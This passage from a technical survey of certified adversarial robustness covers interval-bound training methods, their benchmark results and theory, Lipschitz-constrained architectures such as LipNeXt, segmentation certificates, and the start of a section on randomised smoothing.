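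CROWN-IBP, by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020), keeps interval limits for the hidden neurons but uses a linear bound for the final margin. This avoids most of the computation in Wong and Kolter's method, which computes tight limits for every layer. On the tiny network, CROWN-IBP gives a margin of at least 1.1 and a loss of 0.287. Zhang and colleagues combined this loss, weighted by β, with the plain IBP loss. They reduced β during training, so that the tighter bound stabilises the early stages and the interval bound gradually replaces it.

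SABR, by Mark Müller and colleagues (2023), computes interval bounds over a smaller box. An attack first looks for the worst input, and SABR centres the box on the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set. Here the attack finds (0.4, 0.4). Shifting a box of half the original radius to fit puts its centre at (0.45, 0.45), so both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The upper limit of h1 is now 0.1 and the lower limit of h2 is still 1.2, which again gives a margin of 1.1 and a loss of 0.287.

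MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2024), takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. With equal weights, losses of 0.263 and 0.313 give 0.288.

| Training loss | Value on the tiny network | Always at least the true worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.201 | No |
| Adversarial | 0.263 | No |
| SABR, half radius | 0.287 | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.287 | Yes |
| MTL-IBP, equal weights | 0.288 | No |
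| IBP | 0.313 | Yes |

The three middle values are close only because the example is so small. A SABR box can miss the worst input, and the average in MTL-IBP can fall below the true worst case if the attack fails. A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the network is robust. Any guarantee still holds, because it comes from an exact verifier that checks the finished network.

How much of the interval loss to keep depends strongly on ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues got the best results when MTL-IBP gave the IBP loss a weight of only 0.001 to 0.002, and when the radius of SABR's box was 1% to 3% of the full radius. On the tiny network, SABR with 3% of the radius has a loss of 0.265, almost the same as with adversarial training. At 8/255, the best settings were a weight of 0.2 to 0.5 for MTL-IBP and 30% to 50% of the radius for SABR.

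Even a very small interval term lets a verifier prove much more about a network, but the verifier then needs more computation. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with bounding methods alone and 63.24% with an exact verifier. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. Kaulen and colleagues' exact verifier took an average of 47 seconds per image on MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 and 7 seconds on plain IBP networks. Some of the progress since 2018 has therefore come from networks that are more robust but also harder to verify.

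### Learning from a robust teacher

A method from June 2026 changes the attack part of the mixture. AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, starts with an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student network has the same layers, and its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher at x, student at the attacked x) + α × IBP loss.

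The KL term is small when the student's class probabilities for the attacked image match the teacher's for the clean image. The IBP term does not involve the teacher.

Melis and colleagues proved that the KL term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single correct label, which gives the margin a finite target. If a teacher with two classes assigns 80% to the correct one, the KL term is lowest when the student's margin under attack is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At the tiny network's worst-case margin of 1.2, that loss falls by 0.23 per unit of margin, while the KL term falls by only 0.03. Melis and colleagues suggest that the smoother objective helps certified training, but their proof shows only where the target lies.

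| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros for the teachers are estimates based on the first ten images. The verifier failed on all ten, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, the student loses 20 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of accuracy under attack, but we know its true robust accuracy to within one point.

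AD-CERT's lead over earlier methods is small. CC-DIST, which trains the student to copy a teacher's internal features rather than its answers, has a published certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 81.55%. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, so training settings can matter more than the choice between these methods.

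### How much have the methods really improved?

Every method in this family has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method compares only one point on each method's trade-off curve. To compare the curves, Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network found could beat on one accuracy while at least matching on the other. They gave every method the same seven-layer architecture and 300 training runs per benchmark, and an automatic search chose about a dozen or more settings together. Fast bounding methods guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then verified the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

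For each front, the table compares the network that has the highest certified accuracy to the result in *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), an earlier benchmark that had already retuned the methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
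|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5, 56.0 | 69.2, 56.0 | 48.5, 35.3 | 51.0, 35.4 | 26.8, 19.8 | 31.9, 21.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6, 57.1 | 76.3, 60.9 | 48.3, 32.6 | 49.7, 34.8 | 28.4, 22.1 | 30.8, 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9, 63.6 | 79.9, 64.5 | 52.7, 35.3 | 54.9, 35.0 | 30.6, 21.0 | 40.6, 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8, 64.4 | 79.1, 64.6 | 54.3, 35.4 | 51.9, 35.7 | 36.0, 27.7 | 39.8, 30.7 |

CROWN-IBP gained most on CIFAR-10. Another network on its front for 2/255 matched the 57.11% certified accuracy that CTBench reported, with clean accuracy ten points higher. Much of the gain comes from the clean loss. Later researchers had dropped its weight, κ, from IBP and CROWN-IBP as unnecessary, but the search often kept κ above 0.6 to the end of training. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained nearly eight points of certified accuracy and ten of clean accuracy.

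At 8/255, the old and new methods perform almost equally well. Plain IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.74%, and repeated runs of the same settings can vary by about half a point. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the best networks when high clean accuracy matters most. Gowal and colleagues had certified 32.04% in 2018, so the best result from this kind of training rose by less than four points in eight years. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant, reached 40.39% with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. The limit of about 36% therefore seems to come from this kind of training on ReLU networks rather than from the problem itself.

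Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CTBench figures and reported that it had the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, 28.19%. On these fronts, however, the retuned MTL-IBP certified 30.67% at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT leads retuned MTL-IBP by less than half a percentage point.

All of these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this area commonly choose their settings using results on the test images, which lets the settings overfit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to allow comparison with earlier work, then repeated the search with a separate validation set. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop may have occurred because the validation images were taken from the training set, which left fewer images to train on.

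Verifying MTL-IBP's front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours of computing. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 reduced this to 208 hours and left nearly the same networks on the front. The longer limit adds some proofs for almost every network but rarely changes which network is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to collect a few more proofs.

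### Why do loose bounds often train better networks?

Results at large ε suggest that looser bounds make better training losses than tighter ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the quantity that matters. This is partly because the looser bounds are faster to compute, which allows larger networks and more tuning, but researchers have also found reasons in the bounds themselves.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, 2022) identifies continuity and sensitivity as two properties of a bound, besides tightness, that affect training. A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. CROWN, the linear bounding method behind CROWN-IBP, needs a straight line below each unstable ReLU. For a ReLU with output h and input a between l and u, CROWN in its usual form uses h ≥ a if u is at least as large as −l, and h ≥ 0 otherwise. Suppose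 the input ranges from −1.01 to 0.99. CROWN uses h ≥ 0, so the lower limit on the output is 0. Raising the bias by 0.02 changes the range to −0.99 to 1.01. CROWN now uses h ≥ a, and the lower limit drops to −0.99. The true minimum is 0 in both cases, and interval arithmetic returns 0 in both. Gradient descent cannot account for such a jump, because the slope on one side gives no information about the value on the other.

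Sensitivity is how strongly and irregularly the bound changes with the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. A linear bound also contains the ratio u/(u − l) for each unstable neuron, where u and l depend on all the earlier layers. Wong and Kolter's choice of p changes gradually, which avoids jumps, but it contains the same ratios. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter bounds and found that improving one property usually harmed another.

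*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao et al., 2024) looks instead at the networks that training produces. It measures tightness as the true width of the output range divided by the width that intervals give. In the earlier example with the output 5s − 3t, the true width was 0.16 and intervals gave 0.56, so the tightness is about 0.29. For layers without ReLUs, intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. In the example, the path through s contributes +5 and the path through t contributes −9, and intervals don't account for this partial cancellation. Mao et al. found that training with intervals makes networks much tighter, while training with other bounds does not.

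To see where the pressure comes from, suppose training lowers the bias of a1 in the tiny network by 0.1, which narrows the range in which its ReLU is on.

| Measure of the worst-case margin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Linear bound | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Interval bound | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The change does not lower the loss in adversarial training. It lowers the loss a little when training uses the linear bound, and twice as much with the interval bound. Training on a loose bound therefore pushes the network to lose the features that made the bound loose. This pressure also limits what the network can learn, which Mao and colleagues regard as a cause of the lost accuracy. That explanation is consistent with the success of SABR and MTL-IBP, which apply only as much pressure as the proofs need.

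Training on a tighter bound can still work better when perturbations are small. In Kaulen and colleagues' search, the CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 used the tighter bound until the end of training (β = 1). At 8/255, the networks found by the search ended training almost entirely on plain interval bounds, with a final β between 0 and 0.06. The tighter bound plausibly works better at 2/255 because a smaller perturbation set leaves fewer neurons unstable, and so fewer places where the linear bound can jump or become overly sensitive.

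In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Stefan Balauca and colleagues keep the tight bound and smooth its loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. In the CROWN example, the sudden drop from 0 to −0.99 becomes a gradual slope that training can follow. With this change, tight bounds did better than the leading interval-based methods in many settings on the same architecture. The result supports Jovanović and colleagues' explanation, because smoothing changes how the loss behaves but leaves the bound as tight as before. The averaging adds more computation to a bound that already requires a lot.

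### What can an interval-certified network represent?

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic, applied to any box in the region, returns the function's true range to within δ. So if a robust classifier with a clear margin exists, some ReLU network does the same job and can be certified with intervals. This rules out the simplest explanation for the stalled progress at 8/255, that interval arithmetic is too weak to certify any such network.

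The theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training can find it. Zi Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended it to many other kinds of unit, but the networks they construct grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient general method can build such networks, even starting from a network that is already robust.

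In 2021, a year after their first theorem, Mirman, Baader and Vechev published an impossibility result, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that intervals cannot prove. This is consistent with the 2020 theorem, because there the network is chosen after the property is fixed, whereas here the network is fixed first.

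For example, suppose three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in class A and the outer two in class B. If the decision boundaries are at −1 and 1, every point is robust for any radius below 1. One network for this task computes |x| − 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 and answers B when the result is positive. For inputs within r of 0, interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal r at once, so the upper bound on the output is 2r − 1, which proves robustness only when r is below 0.5.

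A different network does better. Let

R(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU((x − 0.8)/0.4)),

which is 0 up to x = 0.8, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 from x = 1.2. The network R(x) + R(−x) − 0.5 has the same decision boundaries, and intervals prove it robust at all three points for any radius below 0.9. A steeper ramp would bring this closer to 1, as the 2020 theorem promises. But every ramp has some slope, and near the boundary intervals again add together two rises that cannot happen at once. By the 2021 theorem no other design escapes this, so no single network can have interval proofs for every radius below 1.

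This limit is mild for most purposes, since a user usually cares about one chosen ε. A second result in the same paper is stronger but covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with interval proofs at that radius. This result does not apply to the ramp network above, which has two hidden layers.

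Tighter bounds have limits too. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions a ReLU network can compute so that a bounding method returns the exact range on every input box. Tighter methods allow more functions of one input than intervals do, but with several inputs even the triangle, the tightest bound that treats each ReLU separately, cannot be exact for functions as simple as the larger of two numbers. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum of this function is 1, but when it is written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle gives 1.5. No other ReLU network for this function makes the triangle exact on every box.

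This theorem concerns exact ranges, but a robustness proof needs only a bound tight enough to keep the margin positive, so the theorem doesn't limit certified accuracy at 8/255 or any other radius. The impossibility results also don't apply to an exact verifier, which can split the problem into cases. In the |x| − 1 network, splitting at x = 0 leaves one ReLU active on each side, and interval bounds are then enough to prove the point at 0 robust for every radius below 1.

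## Can smoothness be built into the architecture?

After certified training, verifying the network still requires running a bounding method or an exact verifier on every test image. If designers instead limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer, they know in advance an upper bound L on the constant of the whole network. They can then get a proven radius for any input by running the network once and dividing the margin by L, with the constant factor given earlier. But the usual bound, the product of the layers' constants, can be far above the network's true constant.

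### Why the product over layers is loose

Suppose one linear layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Their matrices are diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Each layer can at most double a vector's length, so the product of their ℓ2 Lipschitz constants is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant would still be 1, but the product would be over a million.

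Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which here gives diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The product of the constants is now 1, but the two layers together shrink every vector to a quarter of its length, so the limit is still four times too high. This happens because normalisation controls only the direction that a layer stretches most.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing any length, so all their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches along its main directions) equal 1. A chain of orthogonal layers is also orthogonal, so the product of the layers' constants and the true constant of the whole chain both equal 1, however many layers there are.

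Requiring orthogonal weights need not rule out the functions most useful for certificates. The ideal score for a certificate is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. As Brau and colleagues explain, its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and a score that rises more slowly gives a radius smaller than the true distance. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that if a network computes a function with this kind of gradient and its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, one can replace every matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

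### Units that keep the gradient's length

The nonlinear units between the layers can also shrink the gradient. For example, a ReLU that is off blocks it completely. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with such weights uses only ReLUs, or other nondecreasing functions applied to one value at a time, its gradient can have length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear, so a network of this kind can't compute the absolute value |x|.

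The earlier example, with points at −2, 0 and 2 and decision boundaries at −1 and 1, shows how this can weaken the robustness guarantee. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 computes |x| − 1, but each of its two layers has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 reduces the product of their norms to 1. If the bias is adjusted to keep the boundaries in place, this also halves the score to (|x| − 1)/2. The score at 0 is then −0.5, which proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.5. A network that uses the absolute value as its unit computes |x| − 1 with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. This proves all three points robust for every radius below 1, which interval proofs cannot do for any network.

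Anil and colleagues proposed a unit called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it turns the pair (3, 5) into (5, 3). Sorting only changes the order of the values, so the gradient keeps its length. MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive in these networks, because a pair of numbers can be sorted by rotating it 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating it back.

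They also proved that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues caution that this result holds for ℓ∞ distance and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2 distance, which most certificates of this kind use.

The case against the ReLU assumes that layers simply follow one another. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any function with the same bound if they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The simplest such layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

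### Ways to build the layers

An ordinary training step does not keep a weight matrix orthogonal. Early work added a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this made the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so it did not strictly limit the constant. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights W from it. In the table, I is the identity matrix, θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped, and A = θ − θᵀ.

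| Method | How it computes W | Property of W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divide θ by its spectral norm | Norm 1, but may shrink other directions |
| Björck iteration | Start from a rescaled θ and repeat W ← W·(3I − WᵀW)/2 | Approaches orthogonality |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if one keeps enough terms |
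| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | Shrink each column of θ according to its length and its overlap with the other columns | Norm at most 1 |

The Björck iteration works on all singular values at once. Over three rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds at each training step and 15 or more at the end, when the limit has to hold tightly. For two-by-two matrices, A has one free number, t, and the matrix exponential is a rotation by t radians. AOL turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity because the matrix's columns are orthogonal, whereas spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 0.25).

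Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image and are harder to make orthogonal. The Cayley method moves the image into the frequency domain and back at every layer. The original exponential method sums its series again for every image.

Better software has removed much of this burden. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) collects the main methods in one library, and its default orthogonal convolution slows training on ImageNet by only about 10% compared with an ordinary one. In testing, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues also found a mistake in the code of a published unit, the Householder activation. The code lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the unit's constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten layers of such units, the true constant could be up to 32 times the one used in the certificates.

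### Putting the certificate into the loss

Training also has to enlarge the margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, did this by adding one more class, which stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of the extra class is the largest value, over every other class i, of

score of i + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε,

where Kᵢ and Kⱼ limit how fast the scores of the two classes can change. This is the highest score the strongest rival could have after a change of size ε, once we also count the largest possible fall in the winner's score. If the predicted class still wins, the prediction comes with a proof.

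For example, if the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and all limits equal 1, the extra class scores 3 + 1 = 4 at ε = 0.5, so the network is certified at this input. At ε = 1.2 the extra class scores 5.4, and the network abstains. Training uses the ordinary loss, with the extra class always counted as wrong. At ε = 0.5, the extra class lowers the probability of the correct class from 87% to 66%, so a larger margin still reduces the loss.

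Leino and colleagues used ordinary ReLU layers and bounded the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' spectral norms. Training on a loss that uses this bound also tightens the bound, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' method. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues certified 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

Leino and colleagues also showed that a single global constant can, in principle, certify the same points as local constants, contrary to the common objection that it must be a poor substitute. If local constants certify a set of points at radius ε, any two of those points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because their perturbation sets cannot overlap. A function that rises with slope 1 on both sides of a boundary halfway between the classes then certifies the same points globally. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a function.

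Later losses allocate the available margin more selectively. EMMA, described by Brau and colleagues, encourages a large margin mainly over the closest competing class. Another loss puts less emphasis on examples that already have an ample margin.

### Choosing the constant

The choice of L matters even though rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radii, because the usual training loss depends on the absolute size of the scores. When L is small, even a correct answer gets a modest probability, so the loss keeps rewarding larger margins. A network with a large L can reach high probabilities even if its decision boundaries are close to the data.

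LiST, which Chiron and colleagues introduced in July 2026, sets L by calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the training data, LiST uses held-out images to find the number T such that dividing the model's scores by T would best match its confidence to its accuracy. It then replaces L with L/T. This lowers L if the model is overconfident (T above 1) and raises L if it is underconfident (T below 1).

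On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The table compares LiST with networks trained at a fixed L. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
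| L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 0.79% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST with a margin offset | 76.93% | 1.17% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

The calibrated network certifies far fewer images than the one with L = 4. To get high certified accuracy, Chiron and colleagues had to subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, which forces larger margins. With the offset, LiST roughly matches the L = 4 network on accuracy and robustness and is much better calibrated. LiST therefore removes the need to search over L, but the user still has to choose between accuracy and robustness.

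The row for L = 128 also shows that a limit built into the architecture can be loose near the data. That network withstood attacks of size 0.5 on about a third of the images, but its certificates covered fewer than 1% of them at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

### Scaling to two billion parameters

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones performed little better. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute this to the computation needed to build orthogonal weights from unconstrained ones at every training step. Their design, published in January 2026, changes both how the weights are updated and how information moves across the image.

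LipNeXt starts with orthogonal weights and multiplies them by a small rotation at each update, so it needs no free matrix θ. Suppose an update should turn a pair of values by 0.03 radians. Adding the change to the weights would lengthen every vector by 0.045%, and 1,000 such steps would lengthen them by more than half. The exact rotation is the matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation for large matrices. For small steps, LipNeXt uses only the first three terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. In this example, they lengthen vectors by one part in ten million, or about 0.01% over 1,000 steps. After every pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

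The other change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one value per position) preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. They assume that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Blurring, for example, does not preserve length, because averaging neighbouring values turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

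LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block works as follows.

1. Add a learned value to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the first mixing and apply a second orthogonal matrix.
5. Take the absolute value of 75% of the channels.

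Stacking many blocks lets distant parts of an image influence each other. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, while shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%.

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10. BRONet, from 2025, was the strongest earlier network overall. The generated images come from a diffusion model trained to produce pictures like those in the dataset.

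| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
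| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt certified only 0.6 percentage points more of the images at the smallest radius and 3.4 points more at the largest. Generated data made a bigger difference, adding six points at 36/255 to the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters and nearly eight to BRONet. Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

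LipNeXt's main benefit is that it can be scaled up. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius and used no generated images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
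| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per pass through the training data, while BRONet, less than a tenth of the size, took 10.5 minutes. The larger network is faster partly because it uses low-precision arithmetic, which BRONet's frequency-domain convolutions cannot fully use.

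The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher. Its lead at radius 1 is larger, but the only earlier result at that radius comes from a network with 51 million parameters. Tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes show the effect of scaling more clearly. Each time Hu and colleagues doubled the parameters by widening the layers, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, from 22.9% at 64 million parameters to 30.0% at a billion. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no gain.

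### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are hard to compare

LipNeXt's 81.7% can't be compared directly with the certified accuracies of about 65% and 36% that training on bounds reached on CIFAR-10, because LipNeXt's figure is for ℓ2 distance and the others are for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 and 8/255.

An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 and an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 each allow changes to a CIFAR-10 image that the other excludes. If each of d input values changes by an amount a, the ℓ2 distance is a·√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. But the ℓ2 guarantee covers a change of 36 steps in a single value, which the ℓ∞ limit excludes.

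| Guarantee on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ radius it implies | ℓ2 radius it implies |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 36/255 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 108/255 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

The second row allows one rough comparison. The smaller LipNeXt, trained without generated images, certified 45.9% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so it is provably robust on at least that share at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP network certified 64.6% at 2/255, with slightly lower clean accuracy. The comparison disadvantages LipNeXt, which was trained for ℓ2 robustness, but it shows that LipNeXt's higher headline figures don't mean stronger protection when every pixel may change. A network would need a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in this way, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results.

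The ℓ∞ radius implied by a given ℓ2 radius shrinks as images grow. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 implies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255. Designers concerned with ℓ∞ changes can instead limit each layer's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant by keeping the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron to at most 1. SortNet, which did better than interval-based training at 8/255, also limits the ℓ∞ constant.

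### One certificate for a million pixels

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel, so an exact verifier would have to handle a separate margin for each pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead used a network with a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. They chose a convolutional design because standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

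Each pixel has its own certified radius, but an attacker cannot use the full ε on every pixel. Together, the output scores for all pixels move by an ℓ2 distance of at most L·ε, and the pixels share that distance. Changing the prediction for a pixel with radius r uses up r² of a total of ε². In the worst case, the attacker therefore changes the least robust pixels first, until the total runs out.

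For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. Every radius is below 0.1, so certifying each pixel separately would guarantee none of them. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0083, which is within the limit of ε² = 0.01, but adding the fourth gives 0.0164. At most three pixels can therefore change class. The true number may be lower, because there may be no single change to the image that moves the scores this way.

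On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, this method guaranteed that on average at least 81.80% of pixels stay correct under any change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, and at least 77.34% within 0.17. It took about 0.1 seconds per image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A method based on random noise certified 83.13% at 0.1 and 7.5 percentage points more than this method at 0.17, but it needed 80 runs of its network and about a minute per image. Because it was so slow, Massena and colleagues could test it on only 100 images.

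These radii are very small for images of this size. An ℓ2 distance of 0.1, spread equally over every value, changes each one by about a seventieth of a brightness step. Certificates can also be too weak for the task. Massena and colleagues trained another network to outline polyps in images from inside the bowel. The proof took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for use during surgery, but at a distance of 0.1 it guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61.2% of the polyp pixels.

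## Can a model be made smooth by adding noise to its inputs?

Building smoothness into a network requires designing every layer so that the smoothness can be certified. Randomised smoothing instead works with an existing network, using it to classify many noisy copies of an input and taking the majority answer. The resulting model is smooth even if the network is not. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius around an input within which the answer can be guaranteed not to change, given only the vote shares.

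### From a vote to a radius

Any classifier f, called the base classifier, can be turned into a smoothed classifier g by adding Gaussian noise to its inputs. The noise adds to each input value an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return for x plus noise. Nobody can compute the probability of each class exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate these probabilities.

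1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many f puts in class A.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the true probability of A. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that the true probability is below p.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the ℓ2 radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

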